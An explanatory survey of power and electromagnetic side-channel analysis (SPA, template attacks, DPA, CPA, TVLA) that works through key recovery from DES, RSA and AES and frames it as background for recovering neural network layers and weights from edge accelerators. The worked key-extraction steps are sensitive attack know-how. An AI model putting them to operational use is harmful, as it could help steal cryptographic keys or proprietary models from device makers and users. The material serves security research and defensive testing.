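# Power analysis of cryptographic chips and the recovery of neural network layer structure on edge accelerators

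## Power traces, neural network layers and edge accelerators

Power analysis is a way to find out what a chip is computing by recording how much electricity it draws. The technique comes from cryptography. *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), by Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, described how to find the secret keys inside tamper-resistant devices by analysing their power use. The two main forms are simple power analysis (SPA), which reads the visible pattern of one or a few recordings, and differential power analysis (DPA), which uses statistics to test guesses about a secret against many recordings. Since about 2018, researchers have used both against neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most current image and speech recognition.

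Suppose a company sells a smart camera that runs a trained neural network, and the camera's software offers no way to read the network out. A buyer can still open the camera and measure its power use for as long as they like, so how much of the network can they work out? *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies increasingly run their models on cameras, drones and vehicles because this cuts delay, improves availability and keeps users' data off the cloud. It also gives people the companies have no reason to trust physical access to the models. Building a model takes carefully prepared data, a lot of computing and scarce expertise, and *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) points out that stealing one costs less. The thief may be someone other than the device's owner. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), a survey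 of such attacks, gives the hypothetical example of a hospital employee measuring a portable ultrasound machine.

### Why power use carries information

Almost all digital chips use a transistor technology called CMOS. A CMOS gate connects its output wire either to the supply voltage, which stands for 1, or to ground, which stands for 0. Keeping the wire where it is takes little energy. Changing it takes more, because charge has to flow on or off the wire, and Peeters, Standaert and Quisquater (2007), in *Power and Electromagnetic Analysis*, single out this flow as the largest part of a gate's consumption and the part that matters most for side channels. (A side channel is a physical by-product of computation, such as power use, timing or electromagnetic emission, that carries information about it.)

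The average switching power is P = αCV²f, where C is the capacitance, or how much charge the wires and gates hold at a given voltage; V is the supply voltage; f is the clock frequency; and α is the share of the circuit that switches in a clock cycle. With a steady supply and clock, V and f are constant, so switching power varies from moment to moment with which parts of the circuit are active and how many of their wires flip. Chips also use power when current leaks through idle transistors. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, note that this leakage has grown as transistors have shrunk, and that in devices with large memories it can rival the switching power.

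The switching depends on both the operation and the data, and *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) gives an example of each. A processor may use one circuit to add two numbers and another to load a register, and the two circuits draw different amounts of power. Even when the operation is the same, adding the hexadecimal bytes A7 and B9 may flip more transistors than adding 01 and 00. The effect of a single transistor is too small to see in a recording of a large chip, but it produces a weak correlation that can be detected with enough recordings. Each recording, called a trace, is a sequence of measurements taken over time while the chip computes.

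To exploit the dependence on data, an analyst needs a leakage model, a rule that predicts power use from the value the chip is handling. The two standard models count bits. The Hamming weight model counts the 1s in a value, and the Hamming distance model counts the bits that change when one value overwrites another. For example, if the chip overwrites 10110010 with 11011001, five bits change, so the Hamming distance is 5. If it writes 10110011 instead, only the last bit changes, so the distance is 1. Both new bytes have a Hamming weight of 5, so the weight model predicts the same power use for either, while the distance model predicts more for the first.

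In *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, Brier, Clavier and Olivier combine the two rules in one formula, W = aH(D ⊕ R) + b. W is the power used, D is the new value, R is the value it replaces (the "reference state"), and H(D ⊕ R) is the number of bits in which D and R differ. The constant a converts that number into power, and b covers the chip's other power use and noise. Hamming weight is the special case in which R is zero, as on chips that clear a bus between values.

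This model is crude, but it fits small processors surprisingly well. Brier and colleagues often found correlations of 60% to over 90% between predicted and measured power on a range of chips. Peeters and colleagues got 0.975 on an 8-bit microprocessor, which rose only to 0.985 when they allowed for the fact that a flip from 0 to 1 uses slightly more power than a flip back. The correlation falls when many bits switch at once and the analyst can predict only some of them. Predicting 4 bits out of 32 leaves about 35% of the full correlation, according to Brier and colleagues' formula. Chips that run neural networks update many numbers at the same time, so this loss matters more for them than for a smart card.

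Moving charge also produces a magnetic field, which varies with the same switching. Researchers therefore use the same leakage models and statistics for electromagnetic measurements as for power measurements, and Horváth and colleagues apply SPA and DPA to electromagnetic traces with little change beyond the name. A power measurement combines the activity of the whole chip, whereas Peeters and colleagues found that emissions close to the surface reflected particular parts of it, such as the data bus. Agrawal, Archambeault and colleagues showed in *The EM Side–Channel(s)* that emissions can also expose devices whose power use an attacker cannot measure. Many of the results on neural networks come from electromagnetic traces, and the word "trace" covers both power and electromagnetic measurements.

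### A small network

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which transforms its numerical input and passes on the result. For example, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits might take in a 28 × 28 grid of grey values and output ten scores, one for each digit.

The first layer is convolutional, which means it slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the nine weights of a 3 × 3 filter by the nine pixels underneath and adds up the products. The size of the filter is the kernel size, and the length of each step is the stride. With a stride of 1, the filter fits into 26 × 26 positions, so eight filters produce eight 26 × 26 maps, each of which responds to a different small pattern, such as an edge. An activation function then makes the result non-linear. The most common one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with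 zero. Without a non-linear step, any stack of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

A pooling layer then shrinks the maps. Max pooling with a 2 × 2 window keeps only the largest of every four neighbouring numbers. The last layer is fully connected, so each of its ten nodes takes a weighted sum of all 1,352 numbers left after pooling.

| Layer | Settings | Output | Weights | Multiplications per image |
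|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 8 filters, 3 × 3 kernel, stride 1 | 26 × 26 × 8 | 72 | 48,672 |
| Max pooling | 2 × 2 window, stride 2 | 13 × 13 × 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully connected | 10 nodes | 10 | 13,520 | 13,520 |

(Filters and nodes usually also add a learned constant, the bias, which the table leaves out.)

The settings in the second column are hyperparameters, which the designer chooses before training. The number of filters or nodes in a layer is its width. The layer structure consists of the hyperparameters and the types, order and connections of the layers. The weights are the numbers that training produces. Without trained weights, a network with exactly this structure could still fail to recognise anything.

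The layers also differ in how much computation they require. The convolutional layer holds about half a percent of the weights but does more than three quarters of the multiplications, because it uses each weight 676 times. The fully connected layer uses each of its weights once, and the pooling layer does no multiplication. Chips usually carry out both convolutional and fully connected layers as matrix multiplications. Qaiss and colleagues attribute most of the arithmetic and running time in neural networks generally to matrix multiplication, and they expect it to dominate the physical leakage as well.

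Bit-counting also applies to a network's weighted sums. A simple processor computes such a sum by adding one product at a time to a running total. If the total is 178 and the next step multiplies an input of 13 by a weight of 3, the new total is 217. In binary these totals are 10110010 and 11011001, the bytes from the example above, so the update flips five bits. A different weight could have flipped more or fewer. Qaiss and colleagues model the leakage of networks this way, using the Hamming weight of each running total or the Hamming distance from one total to the next. Each total is an intermediate value that depends on both an input the attacker may know and a weight the attacker does not.

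### Inside an edge accelerator

An edge accelerator is a chip, or a block of a chip, that runs trained neural networks inside a local device instead of a data centre. Some are FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture. Others are small graphics processors, such as Nvidia's Jetson line, or fixed-function chips that only run neural networks. Google's Coral Edge TPU is a fixed-function chip with unusually good public documentation. *Physics at the Edge* (Vergani, Utaegbulam and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of it on simulated neutrino events, lists it at about $75 and 2 watts, compared with 400 watts for a data-centre graphics processor. At 2 watts, it performs up to 4 trillion operations a second.

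The Edge TPU does most of its computation in a systolic array, a grid of multipliers in which data flow from unit to unit, so the chip can do many multiplications without going back to memory for each. *Google Neural Network Models for Edge Devices* (2021) describes a grid of 4,096 units (64 × 64), each with a few registers for partial results. *An Evaluation of Edge TPU Accelerators for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes a template whose size the designers can vary, in which each unit contains one or more cores and each core has several lanes of multipliers. In both descriptions, many running totals change in the same clock cycle, and a power trace records only their combined effect.

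The multipliers need a steady supply of weights and data, and memory on the chip delivers these faster than memory outside it. The Edge TPU has roughly 8 MB of on-chip memory. According to Coral's *Edge TPU Compiler*, the compiler decides in advance, one layer at a time, which weights to store there, and if a layer's weights don't all fit, the chip has to fetch all of them from outside during the run. The digit reader above, at one byte per weight, would need less than 14 kilobytes. Large networks don't fit entirely on the chip, so the size of a layer affects where its weights are stored as well as how long its arithmetic takes.

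The compiler's main job is to turn the network into a fixed schedule of operations. Coral's *TensorFlow models on the Edge TPU* limits the network to a set list of operations, which includes convolution, pooling, fully connected layers and the common activation functions, and requires the size of every array of numbers to be known before the run. The compiler packs everything up to the first unsupported operation into a single block for the accelerator and leaves the rest to an ordinary processor. Kurian and colleagues add that the chip does not support conditional logic. A compiled network therefore runs the same layers at the same sizes for every picture, so an attacker interested in structure can expect the same broad pattern in every trace.

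These accelerators also use low-precision numbers. Developers usually train networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers, but the Edge TPU works only with 8-bit integers, so they first have to quantise the model by mapping each weight and intermediate result to one of 256 levels. Coral plays down the loss of accuracy, but Vergani and colleagues found that it depends heavily on the network. Three of the four they tested became substantially less accurate, while the fourth had no significant loss. Because of quantisation, an attacker using power analysis has only 256 possible values to consider for each secret weight.

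A host processor prepares the accelerator's input, starts the run, collects the output, and executes any operations the compiler didn't assign to the accelerator. Coral's *Edge TPU inferencing overview* describes the software that a host program uses to delegate operations to the accelerator. Part of a network's computation may therefore run on a different chip from the one being measured.

### What the attacker has, and what the attacker wants

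Published experiments tend to assume conditions that favour the attacker. In the scheme of Horváth and colleagues, the attacker can get close to the device, can record its power use or emissions, and owns an identical device to practise on. The attacker observes the computation without disturbing it, and the target has no defences against side channels. Many studies also assume that the attacker knows the inputs, including seven of the twelve in the survey's taxonomy that try to recover structure alone.

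Physical access is the most plausible of these assumptions. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, observe that cameras, drones and sensors often sit within anyone's reach and have little protection against tampering. An attacker can easily get a practice device when the accelerator is a $75 part on open sale, but may struggle to when the chip is custom-made. Known inputs are plausible if the attacker can feed the network directly, and less so if the product first crops or rescales pictures in ways the attacker can't see. Kurian and colleagues argue that earlier countermeasures could not run on an off-the-shelf Edge TPU, so it was realistic to assume that chip had no defences.

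An attacker may want a deployed network's inputs, structure or weights. The inputs may be private, as medical images are. The structure may be a trade secret. If the product uses a common design with publicly available weights, the structure alone may be enough to build a working substitute. An attacker who wants the weights also generally needs the structure first. Every weight-recovery method that Horváth and colleagues surveyed either extracts the structure or starts from a known one. Kurian and colleagues, for example, assume the attacker already knows all the hyperparameters. The weights are the most valuable of the three because, together with the structure, they give the attacker an exact copy of the network.

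The main question here is what a power trace reveals about a network's structure. Weights matter here as a test of DPA. Like the key in a cipher, they are a fixed secret that the chip combines with varying inputs, and cryptographers developed DPA to recover such secrets.

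## Simple power analysis: reading a secret from one trace

In SPA, an analyst picks out shapes that repeat or stand out in a trace and works out which operations could have produced them. Kocher and colleagues, who described the method in 1999, noted that it can reveal how a device operates as well as its key. A trace of the cipher DES can show the operations very clearly without revealing anything about the key, whereas in a simple version of RSA the order of the operations reveals the key.

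### The rounds of DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was widely used in the 1990s. It scrambles data in 16 rounds of similar steps, controlled by a 56-bit key that each user chooses, according to *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by the US standards agency NIST. NIST publishes the steps, so only the key is secret.

Kocher and colleagues recorded a power trace of a smart card performing one DES encryption, and the 16 rounds are plainly visible in it. A closer view shows a difference between rounds 2 and 3. The card keeps the key in two 28-bit registers and rotates them, shifting every bit along and moving any that fall off one end to the other. It does this once in round 2 and twice in round 3. The number of rotations in each round is the same for every key, so the difference reveals nothing about the key. In their 2011 introduction to the subject, Kocher and colleagues make the same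 point about another card, where they describe the pattern as a distinctive signature of DES.

Recognising an algorithm can still be useful. The same 2011 article includes a trace from a card generating random numbers, and one stretch of the trace repeats a pattern 16 times. An analyst who didn't know that the card used DES could have guessed it from that count. A trace of AES-128, a newer cipher, shows ten rounds. But once the analyst knows the cipher, the rest of its structure is in the public standard.

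Careless programming can make a DES trace much more revealing. To rotate a register, software often tests the bit that falls off the end and jumps to a different instruction if that bit is a 1. The jump is visible in the trace. In the 1999 paper, Kocher and colleagues compare two stretches of seven clock cycles, one with a jump and one without, and the traces visibly differ at the sixth cycle. If a key bit decides whether the processor jumps, an attacker can read that bit from the trace. A trace zoomed out to show all 16 rounds would look the same whether or not the processor jumped.

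Analysts can also find such jumps by comparing two traces. Kocher and colleagues did this with a device that ran a mobile-phone authentication command twice, with the same key but different data. The traces matched until a conditional branch went different ways in the two runs. The next stretch took 20 clock cycles in one run and 41 in the other, after which the traces matched again.

### Square-and-multiply in RSA

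RSA is a public-key system in which a user publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps another private for decrypting them. To decrypt, a chip raises the encrypted number to the power of a secret exponent d, divides by a public number N, and keeps the remainder. Smart cards use the same calculation to prove their identity. *Power Analysis Attacks of Modular Exponentiation in Smartcards* (Messerges, Dabbish and Sloan, 1999) describes a payment terminal that sends a card a random number to exponentiate. The terminal belongs to a merchant whom the card's owner may have no reason to trust, and it can record the card's power use during the calculation.

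The exponents used in practice are far too large for repeated multiplication, so chips use a shortcut called square-and-multiply. The chip goes through the exponent's binary digits from left to right. For each digit after the leading 1, it squares its running result, and if the digit is a 1, it also multiplies the result by the original number.

Suppose a toy key has N = 55 and public exponent 3, which makes 27 a valid private exponent. To encrypt the message 2, the sender computes 2³ = 8. To decrypt 8, the chip computes 8²⁷ and takes the remainder after dividing by 55. The exponent 27 is 11011 in binary.

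| Digit of d | Operations | Power of 8 reached | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (leading) | none | 8¹ | 8 |
| 1 | square, multiply | 8³ | 17 |
| 0 | square | 8⁶ | 14 |
| 1 | square, multiply | 8¹³ | 28 |
| 1 | square, multiply | 8²⁷ | 2 |

The chip recovers the message in seven operations instead of 26. With S for a squaring and M for a multiplication, the sequence is SMSSMSM. Each S starts a new digit, which is 1 if an M follows and 0 otherwise. The sequence splits into SM, S, SM, SM, for the digits 1, 0, 1, 1. Putting back the leading 1 gives the private exponent, 11011. Someone reading the trace doesn't need to know the message or any of the remainders in the last column.

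Reading an exponent from one trace requires squarings and multiplications to look different. In an RSA trace that Kocher and colleagues published in 2011, multiplications draw more power and appear as taller bumps, so the exponent's digits can be read directly from the trace. Messerges and colleagues tested a smart card that had a dedicated exponentiation circuit. They slid a recording of one multiplication along the trace of a whole exponentiation, looking for matches. Even after they averaged 5,000 recordings, the result showed when each operation took place but not whether it was a squaring or a multiplication. They eventually recovered the exponent using statistical methods. Edge accelerators may pose a similar problem, since they use the same multipliers for different types of layer.

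SPA sometimes exposes only part of a secret, from which an attacker can calculate the rest. One device in the 2011 article leaked 20 bits of a random number each time it made a signature on a 168-bit elliptic curve, another basis for public-key systems. An attacker could use known mathematical methods to recover the signing key from the bits leaked by multiple signatures.

SPA recovers a sequence of operations in both DES and RSA. The published DES standard fixes that sequence, so every key produces the same 16 rounds, whereas in RSA's square-and-multiply the key determines it, so a different exponent produces a different sequence.

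A neural network on a chip like the Edge TPU runs a fixed sequence of layers that doesn't depend on the values of the weights, just as the sequence of rounds in DES doesn't depend on the key. A trace that shows only the order of the layers therefore doesn't reveal the weights. But if the owner hasn't published the layer structure, the sequence is itself a secret, as the sequence of operations is in square-and-multiply.

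### Making the sequence independent of the key

The obvious fix for RSA is to make the chip perform the same operations whatever the key. In 1999, Kocher and colleagues recommended that programmers avoid letting secrets decide which way a program branches. Coron (1999), in *Resistance against Differential Power Analysis for Elliptic Curve Cryptosystems*, applied this rule to the elliptic-curve counterpart of square-and-multiply, which doubles a point on the curve for every digit and adds another point when the digit is a 1. In Coron's version, the chip does the addition every time but keeps the result only when the digit is a 1.

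The same change in RSA means multiplying after every squaring. The toy exponent 27 then produces SMSMSMSM, as does every other exponent with five binary digits (16 to 31). The trace still shows how many digits the exponent has, but no longer shows which are 1s.

The extra multiplications take time. About half the digits of a typical exponent are 0s, so ordinary square-and-multiply needs about 1.5 operations per digit, while the fixed version needs two. Joye and Yen (2003), in *The Montgomery Powering Ladder*, analysed an alternative that also needs two but uses both results. It keeps two running results, and for each digit it multiplies them together and squares one of them. The digit determines only which result the chip squares and where it stores the answers. Because the chip uses every result, the ladder also resists an attack in which someone disturbs a multiplication and checks whether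 the final answer changes. In the fixed version, a correct answer would show that the multiplication was a dummy and the digit was a 0.

These methods stop the order of operations from leaking the secret, but the data being processed can still leak it. Messerges and colleagues warned in 1999 that saving a result might itself be visible in the power trace, and Joye and Yen claimed SPA resistance only on the condition that the two storage locations look alike. Kocher and colleagues noted that on some processors an instruction's power use varies greatly with the numbers it handles. They were more optimistic about fixed circuits for ciphers such as DES, because the power use of most such circuits varies too little for SPA to find the key.

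An experiment in *Blind-Folded* (Hu, Meunier and Encrenaz, 2025) shows that the warning about saving results was justified. Hu and colleagues report that designers of cryptographic software now always aim for a fixed sequence of instructions. The software still has to choose which result to keep, and a common way to do so without branching is to create a word of all 0s or all 1s, depending on the secret digit. On a 32-bit processor, the Hamming weight of that word is either 0 or 32, the largest difference possible. Hu and colleagues tested two versions of exponentiation from Libgcrypt, a widely used cryptographic library, on a small processor. From single traces, and without practice recordings, they recovered on average 100% of the bits of 2,048-bit exponents in one version and 99.998% in the other.

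A fixed sequence of operations also leaves the chip open to DPA. Coron proposed the protected algorithm and described a DPA attack on it in the same paper.

Key-independent execution does not hide a neural network's layers. A compiled network already runs a fixed sequence of operations, and that sequence consists of the layers an attacker wants to recover. To hide them, a designer would have to make different networks look alike in a power trace, which is a much broader requirement than making different keys look alike.

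### Template attacks

SPA by visual inspection fails when noise hides the differences in a trace. Averaging many recordings of the same computation removes much of the noise, but an attacker may get only one. In their 2002 conference paper *Template Attacks*, Chari, Rao and Rohatgi proposed studying the noise on another device beforehand and using that knowledge to interpret a single trace.

Chari and colleagues' main example was RC4, a cipher that uses its key to shuffle a table of 256 bytes. The steps of the shuffle are the same for every key, so the sequence of operations does not reveal the key. After the shuffle, the table keeps changing without any outside input, so an attacker has little opportunity to collect traces of the same key with different data. Inspecting the traces by eye did not reveal the key either. When the researchers subtracted one trace from another, two traces made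 with the same key differed more than two made with different keys. Consistent differences between keys appeared only in averages of several dozen traces.

A template attack assumes that the attacker has an identical device and can program it freely, including with keys of the attacker's choice. The attacker records each candidate computation on that device many times. The average of the recordings is the expected signal, and their scatter around it describes the noise. Together these make up the template for that computation. Given a trace from the target, the attacker subtracts each template's expected signal and calculates how likely that template's noise would be to produce the difference. The attacker then picks the template with the highest probability.

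Suppose that at one moment the template for key A predicts a reading of 10 and the template for key B predicts 14, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. A reading of 11 is half a standard deviation from A and one and a half from B. If the noise follows a bell curve, the reading is about 2.7 times as likely under A. One such reading settles little, but a trace contains many. For N moments, Chari and colleagues use the general form of the bell curve:

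p(n) = exp(−½ nᵀΣ⁻¹n) / √((2π)ᴺ|Σ|)

Here n is the list of differences between the trace and the template's average. The matrix Σ records how much the noise varies at each moment and how the noise at different moments varies together, and |Σ| is its determinant. The correlations between moments turned out to matter a great deal. If noise usually pushes two readings up together, a trace that is high at both may well fit the template, while one that is high at one and low at the other probably doesn't.

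When the researchers ignored these relationships and treated each moment separately, they misidentified up to 35% of traces for key bytes that differed in only a few bits. With the full model, they tested ten key bytes chosen to be hard to tell apart and identified the right one from a single trace 99.3% of the time on average, and 98.1% in the worst case. They estimated a success rate of about 95% across all 256 possible values.

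To recover a longer key, Chari and colleagues keep a short list of likely values for the first byte, extend each with every possible second byte, and compare a longer part of the trace. Because of the cipher's design, a small difference in the key spreads through the later computation, which makes wrong candidates easier to reject. In a test on two bytes, a candidate with the wrong first byte survived in only one of 16,000 traces. Their results for longer keys are extrapolations. Their formula would give about a 79% chance of keeping the right candidate for every byte of a 16-byte key if an attacker treated each byte separately.

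Chari and colleagues call the template attack the strongest possible side-channel attack in information-theoretic terms, since it uses everything a trace contains. That holds only if the templates describe the signal and the noise accurately, and the bell curve is an approximation. They also acknowledge that building so many templates is daunting and that the method's main weakness is its need for an identical device. Mixing random numbers into the target's computation can therefore hinder the attack if the attacker can't control the random numbers on the practice device.

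An attacker with an edge accelerator to practise on can compile any network for it and record the trace. Choosing what to record is harder, because a set of templates can cover all 256 possible values of a key byte but not every possible network. The attacker can make templates of whole networks, which can be used to identify only those networks, or of individual layers, which requires finding where each layer begins and ends in the trace.

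## Differential power analysis: finding a key from many traces

DPA can find a key even if the chip performs the same operations for every key. The attacker records many traces of the chip processing different data with the same key. The attacker then guesses a small part of the key and calculates a number that the chip would have computed in each run if the guess were right. If the guess is right, power use should vary with that number from trace to trace.

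### One byte of an AES key at a time

AES-128, the version of the Advanced Encryption Standard with a 128-bit key, encrypts 16 bytes of data at a time. It first XORs each byte p of the plaintext (the unencrypted data) with the corresponding key byte k. XOR, written ⊕, compares two bytes bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The chip then looks up the result in a table called the S-box, which replaces it with another byte, S(p ⊕ k). NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* lists all 256 entries of the table, which the cipher applies to each byte independently.

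Each S-box output in the first round therefore depends on only one plaintext byte, p, and one key byte, k. An attacker who knows p can predict the output for each of the 256 possible values of k.

Finding the key one byte at a time greatly reduces the work. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Nagpal (2024), in *Power Analysis Attacks*, a lecture at Graz University of Technology, estimates that trying them all at a billion a second would take about a trillion times the age of the universe. Finding the 16 bytes separately takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses.

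An attacker can't use the encrypted output to check a guess for a single key byte, because the later rounds mix all the bytes together. A key with 15 correct bytes and one wrong one produces output that looks as random as any other wrong key's. A power trace lets the attacker check each byte separately because it includes the chip's power use early in the first round, after the chip has used each key byte but before it mixes the results. Later in that round, AES mixes the bytes in groups of four, so a number computed after that generally depends on four key bytes, which together have about 4.3 billion possible values.

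### The difference of means

The original test, which Kocher and colleagues published in 1999, predicts a single bit. The attacker sorts the traces into two groups, according to whether the guess predicts a 1 or a 0 for that bit, and subtracts the average of one group from the average of the other. In symbols:

Δ[j] = ΣDᵢTᵢ[j] / ΣDᵢ − Σ(1 − Dᵢ)Tᵢ[j] / Σ(1 − Dᵢ)

Here Tᵢ[j] is the power reading at moment j in trace i, and Dᵢ is the predicted bit for that trace. The first fraction is the average reading when the prediction is 1, and the second is the average when it is 0.

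If the guess is wrong, the prediction matches the real bit only about half the time, so the sorting is close to random and the two averages converge as the number of traces grows. If the guess is right, every trace is in the correct group. The difference between the averages then converges on that bit's effect on the chip's power use, because everything else that varies from trace to trace averages out.

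The attacker calculates Δ for every moment in the trace, so they don't need to know in advance when the chip handles the bit. For the right guess, a plot of Δ has spikes when the bit affects the power use and is flat elsewhere. Most wrong guesses give a much flatter plot.

Kocher and colleagues demonstrated this on an AES smart card in their 2011 article, using 4,000 traces with random plaintexts. They looked at the last bit of the first S-box output. At the moment when the card computed it, the average reading was 116.9 when the bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0, in arbitrary units. Individual readings in each group had a standard deviation of about 10, so the two groups overlapped heavily. (A 1 can draw either more or less power than a 0, depending on the details of the circuit. The test needs only a consistent difference.)

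They then calculated Δ for all 256 possible values of the first key byte. The plot for the correct value, 103, had large spikes. Nearby guesses such as 102 and 104 had much smaller spikes or none. The attacker can repeat the test for the other 15 bytes using the same 4,000 traces, since each byte only requires sorting them differently.

The 1999 paper used DES, where each S-box takes six key bits, so there are 64 guesses per S-box. Testing all eight S-boxes gives 48 of the key's 56 bits, and the attacker can find the other eight by trying all 256 combinations. Kocher and colleagues described the attack on the last round, working backwards from the ciphertext (the encrypted output), so the attacker doesn't need to know the plaintext. They reported using power analysis to extract keys from almost 50 products.

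### Correlation power analysis

Predicting only one bit can mislead the attacker. Brier and colleagues found that wrong guesses can produce large spikes, which they called "ghost peaks". In one of their examples, two guesses at the key bits entering DES's fifth S-box predict the same value of one output bit for 56 of the 64 possible inputs. If one guess is correct, the other still puts seven out of eight traces in the right group and produces a spike about three quarters as tall as the real one.

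The difference-of-means test also assumes that the other bits in the same word average out, but the S-box ties their values to the predicted bit. These bits can shrink the correct guess's spike or even invert it. Extra traces reduce random noise but don't correct a false assumption about how the chip uses power. In an experiment with 200 traces, Brier and colleagues found that collecting more would not have helped, because the ranking of the guesses had already settled.

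Their alternative, correlation power analysis (CPA), uses the whole number instead of one of its bits. Under the Hamming weight model, the predicted power use for a guess k is the number of 1s in the S-box output:

h = HW(S(p ⊕ k))

The attacker calculates h for every trace and measures how closely the predictions follow the readings, using Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

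In this formula, hᵢ is the prediction for trace i, tᵢ is the reading at one moment in that trace, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages. The coefficient r is 1 if the readings rise in exact proportion to the predictions, −1 if they fall in exact proportion, and near 0 if there is no linear relationship. The scale and starting level of the readings don't affect r, so the attacker doesn't need to know how much power one bit uses or how much the rest of the chip draws.

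This toy example uses five plaintext bytes and two guesses, 2B and 2A in hexadecimal. The S-box outputs come from NIST's table, and the power readings are invented.

| Plaintext byte | S-box output if k = 2B | Number of 1s | S-box output if k = 2A | Number of 1s | Power reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | FE | 7 | D7 | 6 | 23 |
| 1B | 04 | 1 | C7 | 5 | 13 |
| 51 | DA | 5 | 21 | 2 | 21 |
| 43 | 45 | 3 | F9 | 6 | 15 |
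| 7B | 53 | 4 | D1 | 4 | 18 |

In the first row, 27 ⊕ 2B is 0C. The S-box replaces 0C with FE, which is 11111110 in binary and so contains seven 1s.

For the guess 2B, the predictions average 4 and the readings average 18. Multiplying each prediction's difference from 4 by the matching reading's difference from 18 and adding the products gives 36. The squared differences add up to 20 for the predictions and 68 for the readings, so r = 36 / √(20 × 68), or about 0.98. The same calculation for 2A gives about −0.25, so the readings fit 2B far better, even though the two guesses differ by only one bit.

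Five traces would not be enough in practice, because one of the 254 guesses still to test could easily fit five readings this well by chance. Nagpal explains that as the number of traces grows, the correlations for wrong guesses shrink towards zero, while the correlation for the correct guess settles at its true value.

Brier and colleagues tested CPA against DES on an 8-bit chip whose leakage they had already modelled closely. With only 40 traces, the correct guess had the highest correlation for all eight S-boxes, at 87% to 92%, while the best wrong guess reached between 67% and 77%. With 100 traces from a 32-bit chip, the correct guess's correlation was lower, at 47% to 82%, but it was still the highest every time, and no wrong guess exceeded 43%.

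Those conditions were favourable. In the 32-bit test, for example, the researchers knew exactly how the software stored its S-boxes and which value each output replaced. They acknowledged that the need for a good leakage model is CPA's main drawback. The difference-of-means test requires less of the attacker, and they thought it would remain useful for some specialised circuits whose power use is too hard to model.

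### Why noise raises the number of traces

The AES smart card shows how averaging overcomes noise. The two groups' averages differed by 5 units, but the readings within each group had a standard deviation of about 10, so a single reading reveals very little about the bit. If an attacker splits N traces into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between the averages (its typical random error) is about 20/√N for this card, which shrinks as the attacker collects more traces.

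With 100 traces the standard error is 2, so the real difference of 5 is only 2.5 times as large. An attacker who tests 256 guesses at thousands of moments will see many chance differences that big. With 4,000 traces the standard error falls to about 0.3, which makes a difference of 5 unmistakable. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of traces, so noise with twice the standard deviation requires four times as many traces.

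The same relationship holds for CPA. Brier and colleagues' formula for the correct guess's correlation, ρ, can be rearranged as:

1/ρ² = 1 + (noise variance / signal variance)

The signal variance is the part of the variation in power use that comes from the predicted bits, and the noise variance is the rest. ρ is 0.5 when the noise variance is three times the signal variance, and 0.1 when it is 99 times as large. According to Nagpal, the number of traces needed grows with 1/ρ², so the second case takes about 25 times as many traces as the first.

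Some of this noise is electrical, such as the random motion of charge in a warm circuit. Some comes from traces that don't line up in time, which mixes readings from different steps of the computation. Activity elsewhere on the chip also adds noise, as does any bit the attacker doesn't predict.

Needing more traces doesn't always make an attack much harder. In 2011, Kocher and colleagues also attacked AES on an FPGA, which leaked less information per encryption than the smart card did. But the FPGA encrypted so quickly that they could use 65,536 encryptions from a single long recording. The attack took 125 seconds, from starting the encryptions to calculating the complete key.

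### Detecting a leak without recovering a key

Product testers often want to know whether a chip leaks at all, without spending the time to attack it. A common method is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA). Rambus' *Detecting and analyzing side-channel vulnerabilities with TVLA* explains that this method looks for leakage directly instead of trying to recover the key. The tester records two groups of traces and compares their averages using Welch's t-test, which divides the difference by its standard error. In one version, the chip encrypts the same input every time for the first group and random inputs for the second. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, the chip's power use depends on its data.

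Modern implementations of AES can still fail this test. *Side-Channel Leakage Assessment of an FPGA-Based AES-256 Implementation Using TVLA* (Waszkiewicz, 2026) applied it to AES with a 256-bit key, using 20,000 traces for each configuration. The power traces showed significant leakage at 84 points and the electromagnetic traces at 10, so the design failed the criteria in ISO/IEC 17825, an international standard for this kind of testing. The longer key would add little protection against DPA, because guessing its 32 bytes separately takes only 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses. The attacker does have to find the first 16 bytes before starting on the rest.

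Waszkiewicz's result is evidence of leakage, not a key recovery. The t-test compares fixed inputs with random ones without guessing the key. A significant difference could come from the chip loading the plaintext, which the attacker may already know. Even if it comes from a key-dependent number, the attacker still has to identify that number, predict it from a small part of the key, and choose a leakage model that fits.

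eShard's *AES-256 Climbing*, a security company's account of testing another AES-256 design on an FPGA, illustrates the difference. The t-test found leakage, but when the testers looked for a correlation with the Hamming weight of the S-box output, the prediction used in the toy example, they found no obvious weakness. In that design, each result overwrites the previous one in a register, so the Hamming distance may be a better guide to its power use.

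### What makes ciphers suitable targets

DPA and CPA work well on ciphers because ciphers meet five conditions:

1. The algorithm is public. Anyone can look up the AES S-box and calculate its output for any plaintext byte and any guess. Secrecy doesn't necessarily prevent the attack, since Kocher and colleagues reported in 1999 that they had also used DPA to work out unknown algorithms. They did so by testing hypotheses about what a device was computing, and each hypothesis had to be specific enough to make predictions.

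2. The key is fixed, and the chip uses it in small, independent parts. Because the key doesn't change, every trace adds evidence about the same 16 bytes. One defence that Kocher and colleagues proposed was to scramble the key after each transaction, so that an attacker could not combine traces from different transactions. Because the parts are small and independent, the attacker can test every value of one byte without knowing the others.

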